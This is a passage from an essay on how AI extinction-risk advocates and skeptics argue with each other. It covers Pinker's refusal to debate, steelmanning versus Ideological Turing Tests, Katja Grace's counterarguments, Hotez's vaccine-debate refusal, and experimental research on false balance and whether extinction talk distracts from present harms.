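At the start of October, after the refusal and before Alexander's reply, Shapira discussed the affair with the writer Robert Wright, whose book on AI has a chapter about Pinker. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* lists three segments on it, totaling nearly thirteen minutes. They spent about three and a half minutes on the question "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?" and slightly longer on Pinker's view of instrumental convergence. "Us" presumably means people who worry about AI, or at least the two hosts, neither of whom was neutral on the question.

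The best argument that Pinker owes his opponents an answer is the size of his audience. When someone repeatedly tells a very large audience that a view is preposterous, the people who hold that view can fairly expect him to answer their reply. Pinker accepts this much, but he and Alexander disagree about whether the duty includes debating in public.

A live debate has the advantage that an opponent can repeat a question. Aaronson ended his last response in 2022 by asking whether Pinker was predicting that it would be thousands of years before machines surpassed people at everything important, or that they might do so this century and it would be fine because they would still be tools. Pinker discussed driving and vacuum cleaners in his reply but gave no date. Aaronson could have asked again in a live debate. But when Tegmark pressed Mitchell for a probability in front of a full hall in Toronto,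 she didn't give him one.

People find it harder to disown views they have put in writing. Alexander had such good material in October because Pinker had put his doubts on record in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and anyone could look up what he had said, including the qualifications that Alexander left out. Famous people also couldn't meet a general obligation to debate in person, because they get far more challenges than they could accept. The challengers who most want an audience don't reliably have the best arguments.

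So Pinker owed the advocates an answer, and he gave one that takes an hour to read. They still have some grounds to complain about where else he made his case. Four days after the essay appeared, he was a guest on the podcast of Michael Shermer, who runs *Skeptic* magazine. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduced him as someone who thinks the doomers' arguments "deserve a lot more scrutiny", but the title gives little reason to expect much scrutiny of Pinker's own arguments. Pinker objected to contests with a vote, and most of his objections wouldn't have applied to a long conversation with an opponent and no vote, like the one he had already had with Russell.

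### The emails with Richard Hanania

The harsh remarks that Marginal Revolution quoted in March 2023 came from an email discussion between Pinker and the political writer Richard Hanania, more than three years before Alexander's challenge. Hanania had published an article arguing that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, and Pinker wrote to him about it. Hanania posted the emails in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, where he wrote that his conversations with Pinker and Robin Hanson, whom he had just interviewed, had "shifted my views quite a bit".

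No one involved in the 2026 exchange has reported anything similar about the other side's arguments. Hanania gave Pinker a reason to distrust people who think as he does, suggesting that years of defending *g* against bad objections might have led its defenders to imagine intelligence as a single scale that includes animals, people and machines. Pinker's critics used *g* this way in 2022, and Alexander did so again in 2026.

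Hanania's account is limited evidence. He was reporting on himself and didn't say how far he had moved. He called Pinker and Hanson "two of the smartest anti-doomers alive", so he presumably became more skeptical, but his article suggests he was leaning that way before the emails began. He also knew both men personally and had only recently started looking into the question, so the emails can't show how a committed advocate responds to Pinker. Alexander had far more to lose by changing his mind, since he had co-written a forecast in which AI kills nearly everyone and had just told his readers that Pinker's writing on the subject was dishonorable.

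## Stating the other side's best case: steelmanning and its critics

Neither Pinker nor Alexander described the other's view in words the other would have accepted. An advocate can try to do this without a debate, by writing out the skeptics' case as well as possible. Many people call any such attempt a steelman, but steelmanning is only one of at least three different practices, and some of the best-known AI risk advocates think it is the worst of them.

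### Three ways to restate an opponent

A steelman is the strongest version of a view one rejects, the opposite of a straw man. People can disagree about which version is strongest. Addison (*In favor of steelmanning*, 2023) says the steelmanner decides, because the steelmanner is the one trying to learn something. If the opponent dislikes the result, the steelmanner may have more to learn from them, but in Addison's view nobody has made a mistake.

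The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test in June 2011 to check claims of open-mindedness. Another economist, Paul Krugman, had said that liberals can describe what conservatives think, while conservatives get liberals absurdly wrong. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, quotes Krugman calling one side "open-minded and sceptical" and the other dogmatic. Caplan (2011) replied that this was easy to measure. He would join five randomly chosen liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Voters guessing at random would pick the impostor one time in six, so an impostor who got about 17% of the votes would pass.

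The first public attempts were much looser. People posted essays under their own names, and a commenter at Econlib (2011) pointed out that readers knew the writers' real politics and would judge them accordingly. The libertarian law professor Ilya Somin tried to write as a liberal, and most of the readers who responded thought he had failed. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he attributed this partly to readers being on their guard and partly to his leaving out much of the aggressive rhetoric. If he was right about the rhetoric, a person can understand the arguments well and still fail by getting the tone wrong.

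The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended a rule that he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. A critic should first restate the opponents' position so clearly and fairly that they thank the critic and wish they had put it that way themselves. The critic should then list the points on which they agree and mention anything learned from the opponents before starting to criticize.

In practice, the methods differ in who judges the restatement. The writer judges it in steelmanning, a panel of people who hold the view judges it in Caplan's test, and the opponent judges it under Rapoport's rule.

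### Mitchell's argument, restated three times

At the Munk Debate, Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. The blog post *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) likewise argues that because budgets and attention are limited, a focus on existential risk may cause people to overlook other risks.

An AI risk advocate might steelman the case for tackling present harms first as follows. Regulators can handle only a few problems at once. Fraud, surveillance and biased decisions are certain, while extinction is only possible. Governments that learn to control today's systems will also be better at controlling dangerous ones later. So even someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% should start with present harms.

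Mitchell didn't make that argument, though it is a good one and many advocates could accept most of it. It treats extinction as a real risk that should be dealt with later, whereas she thinks the fear is unfounded speculation. The advocate has replaced a disagreement about whether the danger exists with a much more comfortable one about when to address it.

To pass Caplan's test, the advocate would have to leave out the 5% and write, without any "even if", that no evidence supports the extinction scenarios, that researchers have wrongly predicted superintelligent machines for decades, and that frightening headlines give people a false idea of what AI can do while AI is already harming some of them. Readers who agree with Mitchell would then try to tell the advocate's text apart from texts by real skeptics.

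Under Rapoport's rule, the advocate would send the same text to Mitchell and wait for her to approve it. The next steps would also be fairly easy. The advocate could agree that AI harms people today and that companies exaggerate what it can do, and could thank her for correcting the story about GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA. Only then would the advocate criticize her argument. Byrnes replies that the distraction argument works only for someone who already thinks the risk is negligible. That is a reasonable criticism of the version Mitchell would approve, but it fails against the steelman, which includes the concession that the risk is 5%.

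### Grace's list of holes

In August 2022, Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a long critique of her own side's reasoning. Grace (2022) first set out the argument for extinction risk in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be bad for humans, and systems with bad goals will probably then ruin the future. She then listed the weaknesses she saw in the argument. A later copy was advertised as covering "sixteen weaknesses".

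One of her main objections was to the term "goal-directed". Advocates expect AI systems to have goals partly because such systems are useful to businesses and training might produce them by accident. They also make "coherence arguments", reasoning that inconsistent preferences lead to avoidable losses. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap, and end up with the fruit they started with and less money. A system under pressure to avoid such losses might therefore become more consistent in what it pursues.

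Grace replied that these reasons may not all support the same kind of goal-directedness. A company wants software that gets a job done, but that software needn't have one consistent aim that it would pursue in every situation, whatever the consequences. In the extinction argument, an AI is dangerous because it has that kind of aim. The pressure towards consistency may be real but too weak to give a system such an aim.

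She also questioned the idea that human values are so fragile that an AI that learned them slightly wrong would create a worthless world. She compared values with faces, which are also complicated. Someone might have predicted that a machine learning to draw faces would leave out the noses, but image generators learned to produce convincing faces.

An advocate can answer that producing a typical face is different from searching for the most face-like image possible. A program that searches for the picture that scores highest on a face detector often finds a strange pattern that no person would call a face. A superintelligence trying to maximize something it had learned to value might go wrong in the same way. But people don't usually pursue their values like that. Someone who loves their husband doesn't look for whatever would most strongly set off the feeling of love. So the advocate's answer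 depends on whether an AI would treat its values as a score to maximize, which brings the argument back to what "goal-directed" means.

Like Ball's later objection to Tegmark, her objection to runaway self-improvement was that a feedback loop can run at any speed. Suppose an AI takes a year to design a successor twice as capable as itself, and each successor designs another twice as capable again. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so even an endless series of rounds finishes within two years. If the problems get harder as quickly as the designers get smarter, each round takes a year and ten rounds take ten years. Only the faster loop leaves nobody time to react. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* replied that the incentive to outcompete rivals is so large that somebody will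 certainly try it. The reader also thought the work would be easy, since a few insights from a small number of people had produced most of the recent progress. The incentive would lead people to start the loop, but only the claim about easy insights bears on its speed, which Hanson and Yudkowsky were disputing in 2008.

Grace concluded that it was reasonable to worry about AI, but she couldn't see how anyone would come to think catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely. She was reporting her own doubts rather than imagining what a skeptic might say, so her essay isn't a steelman, and nobody could accuse her of misrepresenting anyone. The essay is also better evidence of openness than a steelman would be, because she was weakening a case her colleagues relied on.

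Replies came quickly. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* is by someone who thought all three steps likely and said that changing their mind about any of them would change their overall assessment. The writer therefore went through each counterargument to see whether it changed their mind. Someone who took criticism seriously would do this, whatever they finally decided. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) were less persuaded. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, they argued that existing work had already answered her objections, or that the objections don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument for risk.

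Advocates can legitimately switch to a different version of their argument, since a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it is bad. But in doing so they are steelmanning their own side. A skeptic who finds a hole in the argument and then hears that a better version exists may reasonably wonder which version the advocates actually rely on, and whether they would give up the conclusion if that version failed too.

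Hanson recommended the essay on Twitter that December, according to *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022), a page that collects such recommendations. He didn't say that it stated his own view, but after making related skeptical arguments for fourteen years, he thought an insider had made the case well enough to send people to it.

### Shapira speaks for Balik

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The attacker had posted about thirty messages in PauseAI's online chat group. Shapira, a PauseAI member, condemned the attack and used Twitter to invite anyone who blamed advocates for it to come on his show. Steven Balik, a short seller and data engineer with a following among investors, was one person who came on.

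Shapira and Balik argued mainly about a March 2023 article in *Time*, in which Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to stop the development of advanced AI and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Shapira thought this was an ordinary point about treaties, since any treaty needs some way to deal with a country that breaks it. Balik thought it was agitation, and that this sort of rhetoric leads to violence.

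About 31 minutes into the fifty-minute episode, Shapira tried to state Balik's side of the argument. The show titled this chapter "Liron Passes the Ideological Turing Test". It runs for nearly fifteen minutes and is followed by a 75-second chapter on common ground.

A host who titles a chapter this way is judging his own performance. Under Caplan's method, the judges would have been people who agree with Balik, and under Rapoport's rule, Balik himself. A clip at the start of the episode, apparently from near its end, suggests that even a successful restatement hadn't settled much. In it, Balik says that Yudkowsky is "calling for bombing stuff". Shapira protests that they had spent the whole discussion agreeing that it was only a minor agitation. Balik answers that if Yudkowsky is going to mention airstrikes, he will call Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist", Balik's own word for someone who combines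 terrorism with esoteric ideas.

Shapira had also chosen which of Balik's views to restate. He said he would ask about Balik's general position, but made the *Time* article the central question. In his opening statement, Balik mostly argued that AI companies and people like Yudkowsky both spoke in a quasi-religious, confusing way about a technology he thought was close to its limits, while huge sums of money went into it and ordinary people felt left out. On this view, violent rhetoric is one symptom of a wider problem, and the labs are as responsible for fixing it as MIRI is. Shapira could therefore have explained perfectly why Balik read the article as a call for violence and still have missed most of what bothered him.

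Another guest who discussed the same charge, John Alioto, objected to Shapira's description of his own side. When Shapira said that the proposal was for enforcing an "international democratically voted on treaty", Alioto interrupted to say that Shapira was restating it. They then discussed what Yudkowsky should have written, with exceptions for allies and civilians. People can also improve an ally's words without noticing, and the critic then has to argue against a milder text than the one that upset him.

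### The case against steelmanning

Yudkowsky has disliked steelmanning for years. In March 2023, on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, he and Fridman were arguing about whether OpenAI should make GPT-4 open source when Fridman asked him to steelman the other side. Yudkowsky said he didn't believe in the practice. He saw some value in passing an Ideological Turing Test, but he wanted people who were trying to understand him to describe his actual position, not what they considered an improvement on it. When Fridman suggested that steelmanning just meant interpreting someone charitably, Yudkowsky said he didn't want that either. He wanted listeners to choose a reading that fits everything else he has said over a stupid one because it is more likely to be what he meant.

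Yudkowsky's account of how to understand somebody is hard to fault, but it is less satisfying as an answer to Fridman, who had asked for the best case against Yudkowsky's view and got an explanation of how other people should treat it. An advocate deserves credit for preferring a harder test only if he then takes it.

Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, had made the fuller argument the summer before in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (Bensinger, 2022). He argues that what another person believes is a question of fact, so someone who replaces that person's mistaken belief with a better one has answered the question wrongly. They will then find it harder to notice the mistake and to predict what the person will do. He thinks the word "charity" makes this worse, because it can mean being friendly or being accurate, and people slide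 from one to the other. He wants discussions to rely on civility, passing each other's Ideological Turing Tests and looking for cruxes, with steelmanning kept for occasional brainstorming. For him, passing the test means getting the beliefs and reasoning right, without having to imitate anybody's jargon, a standard that would have helped Somin.

Bensinger quotes others who had complained of being steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who has put a lot of money into AI safety, was unsatisfied when people engaged with steelmanned versions of his arguments, because these rarely resembled what he thought. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that steelmanning usually signals that you think the other person is as hapless as the media. He also thinks the steelman tends to be weaker than the original argument.

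Skeptics could make the same complaint. Advocates judge which arguments are strong by their other beliefs, so their steelman of a skeptic will tend to keep the parts of the skeptic's view that fit those beliefs and discard the rest. That is how the 5% got into the steelman of Mitchell. Such a steelman describes a critic who accepts most of the extinction thesis, and advocates already have many critics like that to argue with.

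### Repairing a badly made point

Zack Davis, who writes on LessWrong, thinks Bensinger has it backwards. In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (Davis, 2024), he says he is usually more interested in the world than in other people's models of it. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't have time to learn how. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass as him before they criticize, since that would make it harder to tell him about his mistakes.

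He does want to repair bad criticisms. If an objection is faulty but a repaired version exposes a real weakness in his ideas, he learns something by repairing it, whereas he would learn nothing by rebutting the original. He compares this to how programmers often improve a colleague's suggestion before using it.

Andreessen, for example, argued that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. This is a poor argument, because an AI needn't be alive to be dangerous. A better, related argument is that nobody has shown that training produces systems with stable, far-reaching goals, which is roughly Grace's objection about goal-directedness. An advocate who only refuted Andreessen's remark would miss this argument. But attributing it to Andreessen would misrepresent him, because Grace concluded that the risk was a reasonable concern, while he concluded that it was a cult's delusion.

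In Addison's example, a friend notices that he is sad and tells him to get a dog, because dogs are joyful. He doesn't much like dogs, so the argument doesn't persuade him, but his friend also mentions that having an animal lying nearby makes a home feel less empty. He concludes that he should get a cat. He wouldn't have reached that conclusion by accurately reciting his friend's views on dogs. Addison calls a steelman a kind of fan fiction about someone else's idea, and advises people to say so when that is what they have written. He would try to understand a person accurately during the conversation and play with their ideas afterwards.

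This division seems right. A steelman helps its author find out what is true, while the other two practices help people find out what somebody thinks. The problem arises when an advocate offers a steelman as proof of having listened. Addison admits that accurate restatement is harder and that he often stops at the steelman, which is probably common.

Davis later added a complaint that bears on the cult charge. He quoted a 2008 line by Steven Kaas saying that people who want truth will fix their opponents' arguments for them. By 2017, Yudkowsky was announcing that "Eliezer and Holden" were both on record against steelmanning and that people should stop doing it. Davis thought the community had reversed sound advice and that the reason given was who opposed it. This is a little unfair, because Bensinger's post does give reasons, several of them Yudkowsky's own. But Davis was a member using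 the group's own forum to accuse it of deferring to its leaders, and others answered him civilly. One of them had just reread the post and said he still couldn't pass Davis's Ideological Turing Test.

### What a steelman is worth as a display

Steelmanning is much easier than debating, because the advocate chooses the opponent, writes both sides and decides how much the opponent gets to say. Even a closed group could do it, and might find it useful. A list of skeptical arguments, each with a refutation, can forewarn followers against critics, as leaders do in Nguyen's echo chambers. Such a list gives readers the impression that they have heard the skeptics, when they have heard only an advocate. Using a volunteer to stand in for a skeptic at LessOnline had a similar weakness, though he could at least answer back.

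Passing Caplan's test would be better evidence, though perhaps only slightly. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned it into an experiment on open-mindedness. They recruited 1,200 people on opposite sides of three British disputes, over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Half of them wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that someone on the other side might. People who held each view then rated how much they agreed with the reasons given for it. A writer passed if, for example, vegans agreed with a non-vegan's reasons for veganism at least as much as with those written by vegans.

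Opponents showed a good deal of mutual understanding on all three topics. People who passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational, which somewhat supports treating the test as a sign of openness. But the study can't show whether understanding opponents leads people to respect them or the reverse. And if ordinary people can often give a few convincing reasons for a view they reject, it isn't remarkable when a professional advocate does. Listing a few reasons is also easier than answering an hour of questions from people who know the subject, which is the test Caplan had proposed.

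A written restatement has an advantage over a live debate because the people it describes can check it. Grace's arguments have been public since 2022, so anyone can see whether Jenner and Treutlein answered what she wrote. Mitchell could read an advocate's summary of her view in a few minutes and say what was wrong with it. If the advocate then corrected the text, readers could compare the two versions and see that the advocate had listened to her. Brand and colleagues' method would also be easy to apply to the AI debate. An organizer could mix advocates' accounts of skepticism with skeptics' own, remove the names, and ask skeptics how much they agreed with each.

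## Does debating give the extinction thesis a platform? The charge and the evidence

Some skeptics would probably dislike even a blind test of how well each side describes the other, because it would treat the extinction thesis as one of two respectable positions. The linguist Emily Bender, who has complained about how reporters choose their AI experts, objected in a social media thread to "both-sides-ing" existential risk. She argued that artificial general intelligence, a machine as broadly capable as a person, doesn't exist and so can't do anything. In her view, the burden of proof is on people who make extraordinary claims about it, not on their critics. She ended the thread by telling readers who wanted science fiction to go to the cinema, then come back and hold companies and governments accountable for real harm.

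She also wrote that OpenAI was deep inside the TESCREAL cult. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym for a set of overlapping movements, including rationalism and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres share Bender's worry that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. To critics who hold both views, a debate both makes a cult look respectable and takes time from people AI is already hurting. But an audience could come to respect the extinction thesis without caring any less about biased software, so the two effects need separate evidence.

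### A panel with no skeptic

In late April 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. The speakers were Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips from the panel in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* and criticized them with Nathalie Maréchal, who regards belief in superintelligence generally as cultish.

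Alex Hanna, who directs research at an institute that studies AI's harms, was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centers and labor in passing and spent most of his time on doom. Maréchal objected that the panel had put the danger in an imaginary machine, which excused the people who build AI and profit from it. When people discuss nuclear weapons, she said, everyone understands that humans decide how many to build and when to use them.

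Maréchal's point would hold even if everyone had unlimited attention, so it is harder to answer than the complaint about distraction. But it doesn't fit well with what Krueger said. In one clip he accused AI companies of trying to build systems that can do everything people do and act for long periods without human oversight. Bender noticed the accusation and called it part of what made his argument insidious. It's hard to see what he could have said about the companies to satisfy her.

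Nobody on the panel disputed the extinction thesis, and Bender and Hanna seem to have wanted someone who would. Bender said she agreed with a listener who imagined Sanders looking Tegmark in the eye and asking, with an expletive, what he was talking about. A debate would have included someone to ask that. On their own show, Bender and Hanna respond to recordings of people who can't reply, as Shapira does in his reaction episodes.

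### Refusing to share a stage

Bender is willing to debate other topics. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes a debate the museum staged between her and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on whether chatbots understand what they say. The motion was about her own field and existing products, so she could take part without treating extinction as worth debating. Mitchell, who also thinks that fear of extinction distracts from present harms, debated extinction risk twice. Pinker declined to debate Alexander because of the format, then argued with him at length in writing.

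The best-known refusal of this kind comes from medicine. In June 2023 the presidential candidate Robert F. Kennedy Jr. repeated his claim that vaccines cause autism on Joe Rogan's podcast. Peter Hotez, a vaccine researcher, called it nonsense. Rogan offered $100,000 to charity if Hotez would debate Kennedy on the show, and Elon Musk said Hotez was "afraid of a public debate", according to TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Offers $100,000 to Leading Vaccine Researcher to Debate RFK Jr*. Others raised the offer to about $2 million. Hotez declined, and NPR's *Nobel Prize-nominated infectious disease doc targeted by anti-vaccine groups after refusing debate* (2023) reported that a campaign of harassment, threats and public confrontations followed.

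In *Dr. Peter Hotez on the anti-science movement*, an interview with the American Medical Association, Hotez said that scientists don't usually settle questions by debating. He said they submit papers to journals, whose reviewers may reject them or demand changes, and present their work to critical audiences at conferences. He allowed that there might be exceptions.

His other reason was that Kennedy kept changing his explanation for autism. Hotez had spoken to him by phone several times at the request of the National Institutes of Health. Kennedy first blamed the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, then a preservative, then doctors giving vaccines too close together. Researchers refuted each claim with large, expensive studies, and Kennedy moved on to another. Hotez expected him to do the same in a public debate, raising a new claim each time Hotez answered one.

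The second reason is stronger because it depends on how Kennedy himself had behaved. It also shows that someone can refuse a public debate without being closed to argument, since Hotez had already tried arguing in private. He was willing to return to Rogan's show, but not to debate Kennedy. His refusal didn't take away Kennedy's platform, though. According to Fox News' *Peter Hotez says he doesn't want to debate vaccines with Robert Kennedy*, Kennedy's campaign said Rogan had already invited Kennedy back.

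### Where the comparison with vaccines fails

Skeptics who refuse to debate extinction could make Hotez's complaint about moving goalposts. Maréchal made roughly that complaint when she joked that the goalposts had just moved, after Krueger said that losing control of AI was a worry about agents rather than chatbots. The joke was unfair, because Bostrom was already writing about machines that pursue goals in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT.

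The bigger difference is the evidence. Hotez could point to studies that had tested each of Kennedy's claims, but nobody can run a trial on the extinction thesis, which is a prediction about machines that don't exist yet. Hotez also had nearly all of his profession behind him, whereas AI researchers disagree with one another. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent put a 5% probability on human-level AI leading to outcomes such as human extinction. That result is far from the "overwhelming scientific consensus" Maréchal described when she called the fears "cuckoo". It remains so even though the people who answer such surveys may be more worried than those who don't, and being good at machine learning may not make anyone good at forecasting extinction.

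A median of 5% is also far from the views of Yudkowsky or Tegmark, which makes it difficult to say what a fair balance would be. Respondents with that median would divide about evenly on a motion that the risk is above 5%, but most would reject a motion that extinction is more likely than not. Two speakers on each side would represent them fairly on the first motion and badly on the second. The Toronto motion named no probability, so nobody could have said which side the even split of speakers favored.

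That is why advocates can make the same complaint in reverse, as von Wendt did in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. An advocate could even claim Hotez's role as the scientist whose warning saves lives and who must keep answering people who say there's nothing to fear. When either camp complains of false balance, it assumes it has already won the argument about AI.

### What two disagreeing experts do to an audience

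The psychologist Derek Koehler tested false balance in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He told all participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Those who read the comments were worse at telling how much the panel agreed, although they had the full count. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that they were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

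Koehler had climate change in mind when he began the work, but his experiments used economic questions and film reviews, according to the University of Waterloo, his employer. He measured what participants thought the experts believed, not what participants believed themselves. Someone might come away thinking that economists are divided without changing their own mind about the economy.

A debate can do this kind of harm only where there is a consensus to hide. A debate on AI could mislead in a different way. If Yudkowsky debates someone who puts the risk at almost nothing, viewers might infer that experts are either terrified or unconcerned, when a typical answer in the survey was that the danger is small but far from negligible. A host could try to correct this by reading out the survey results. Koehler's experiments give some reason to doubt that the numbers alone would help, but a later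 study is more encouraging. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* reports that people gave less weight to climate change deniers when they read a statement emphasizing what most experts think.

### When it's better to turn up

*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) came closer to testing a real debate. In three laboratory experiments, 887 students watched a mock television discussion about a vaccine against "dysomeria", a fictional disease. A speaker who denied that the vaccine was safe spoke twice, and in some versions a scientist answered. The students rated the vaccine before and after watching.

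In all three experiments, the discussion made the students less willing to get vaccinated, and a scientist's reply reduced the damage. Adding more scientists didn't reliably help. Students who saw five scientists facing one denier were affected about as much as those who saw three scientists facing three deniers. A short text shown before the program did help, even though it didn't mention whether the coming discussion was misleading. It explained that giving two sides equal time can mislead an audience when the evidence is lopsided.

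The warning helped only a little, though. With the other factors set aside, it accounted for about 4% of the variation in how much students' willingness to get vaccinated changed in the second experiment, and about 2% in the third. A scientist's answer accounted for about 8% and 13%. The warning had a small effect on general attitudes to the vaccine in one experiment and no significant effect in the other.

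Two of the three researchers had already run six online experiments, five on vaccines and one on climate change, with 1,773 participants. They compared leaving the denier unanswered with two kinds of reply. If the denier insisted that vaccines should be 100% safe, a scientist could either present the vaccine's safety record or point out that nobody can guarantee 100% safety for any medical product. Each kind of reply reduced the denier's influence by roughly a fifth to a third of a standard deviation, and combining them didn't clearly add anything. The denier had the most influence when no scientist took part. The scientist's absence made a difference of about half a standard deviation to attitudes, or about 10 points on a 100-point scale if people's attitude changes had a standard deviation of 20 points.

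They concluded that scientists should usually take part, unless refusing would get the discussion canceled, but shouldn't expect much. In most of the experiments, the audience still ended up less favorable to the science than before, even when a scientist had answered. *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* describes similar advice from the World Health Organization's European office, which tells people facing a vocal vaccine denier to rebut the misinformation but avoid giving the denier center stage.

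This is useful advice for skeptics of AI doom, since they can rarely get an event canceled. Sanders would have held his panel whether or not Bender approved. By the same reasoning, an advocate should want to be present when Andreessen says that AI is only mathematics.

The experiments are less helpful for deciding who should count as the denier. The researchers invented the disease, so they could stipulate that the vaccine was safe, but nobody can stipulate who is right about superintelligence. The participants had also first heard of dysomeria only a few minutes before the discussion, whereas most people in an AI audience have used a chatbot and seen films about AI. The researchers measured opinions right after the discussion, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted a week. But the finding that a claim persuades more people if no one answers it probably applies to AI debates too.

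### The loser can gain supporters too

Organizers of Oxford-style debates usually announce which side gained more support, which can hide a gain by the losing side, the fact a critic of platforming most needs to know. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) studied 108 debates that Intelligence Squared, an American debate series, held between 2006 and 2015. Audiences could vote for, against or undecided. In a debate on whether millennials "don't stand a chance", the winners gained 20 percentage points and the losers gained 5. Both teams presumably won over people who had been undecided.

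The Toronto ballot offered only yes or no, so the motion could gain supporters only by winning over people who had voted no. If there had been an undecided option, Bengio and Tegmark might have lost the debate even though more people supported the motion afterward than before. Someone who thinks the extinction thesis shouldn't have an audience cares about the change in its support, and can learn little about that from who won.

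Zhang and colleagues also asked what winning teams do differently. They used a simple method based on counting words. For each team, they picked the 20 words that most distinguished its opening speeches from its opponents', and tracked how often the teams used them later. They also looked for words that one team introduced during the open discussion and the other then used at least twice. Eventual winners picked up more of their opponents' new words than losers did. When annotators checked 50 of these words by hand, they found that opponents had used 26 of them to challenge the point and only seven to support it. (In 13 cases the two teams were just using the same word for different things, a weakness that the researchers admit.)

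The researchers could predict the winner from such patterns about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting who talked more was no better than guessing. Audiences therefore seem to mildly prefer debaters who respond to what the other side has just said. This is encouraging for debate as a format, but it makes the behavior harder to interpret, because an advocate who listens closely and answers each objection may be open to correction or may just know how to win over an audience.

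Mentioning the other side's arguments may also help a lone speaker persuade an audience. In 1999 Daniel O'Keefe, who studies persuasion, combined 107 studies comparing one-sided messages with messages that also covered opposing arguments. The studies had 20,111 participants, according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Outside advertising, messages that raised opposing arguments and refuted them were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided ones. Messages that raised the arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided ones, and no more credible.

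Neither advocates looking for a way to persuade nor skeptics suspicious of why advocates like steelmanning so much should make too much of this. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including this one, and found that the average effects were small. It also concluded that persuaders can't count on any of these choices to work in a given case, even under the conditions that are supposed to favor it.

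The studies are also a poor match for debates, because one author wrote both sides of each message, as in a steelman. In Toronto, LeCun and Mitchell chose their own objections and could reply to the answers. But O'Keefe's results do suggest that an advocate who admits having no answer to an objection may lose votes. If so, such an admission is better evidence of openness than a polished refutation.

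### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

By 2023, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms was respectable enough to appear in a *Nature* editorial, which urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both. As the title hints, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. This is a good reason to discuss the risk, but an editor with limited space must still choose between covering it and covering present harms.

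Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the items consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

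The extinction stories made people more worried about extinction, raising the average rating for existential risks by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a five-point scale of what AI could cause. So exposure alone moves opinion a little, as critics of platforming fear.

There was little sign that the stories made people less worried about anything else. In the first experiment, the stories slightly increased the rating for immediate harms, by 0.18 points. Whatever people read, they thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

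One result went the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This just missed the usual threshold for significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, which they did because about one in 20 tests on pure noise can be expected to look significant. When they repeated the test on a larger sample, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results, but they still count against the view that such stories make readers care much less about present harms.

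*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, notes that the experiments count against distraction only in individuals. They don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators, which are harder to divide between two issues than a person's concern.

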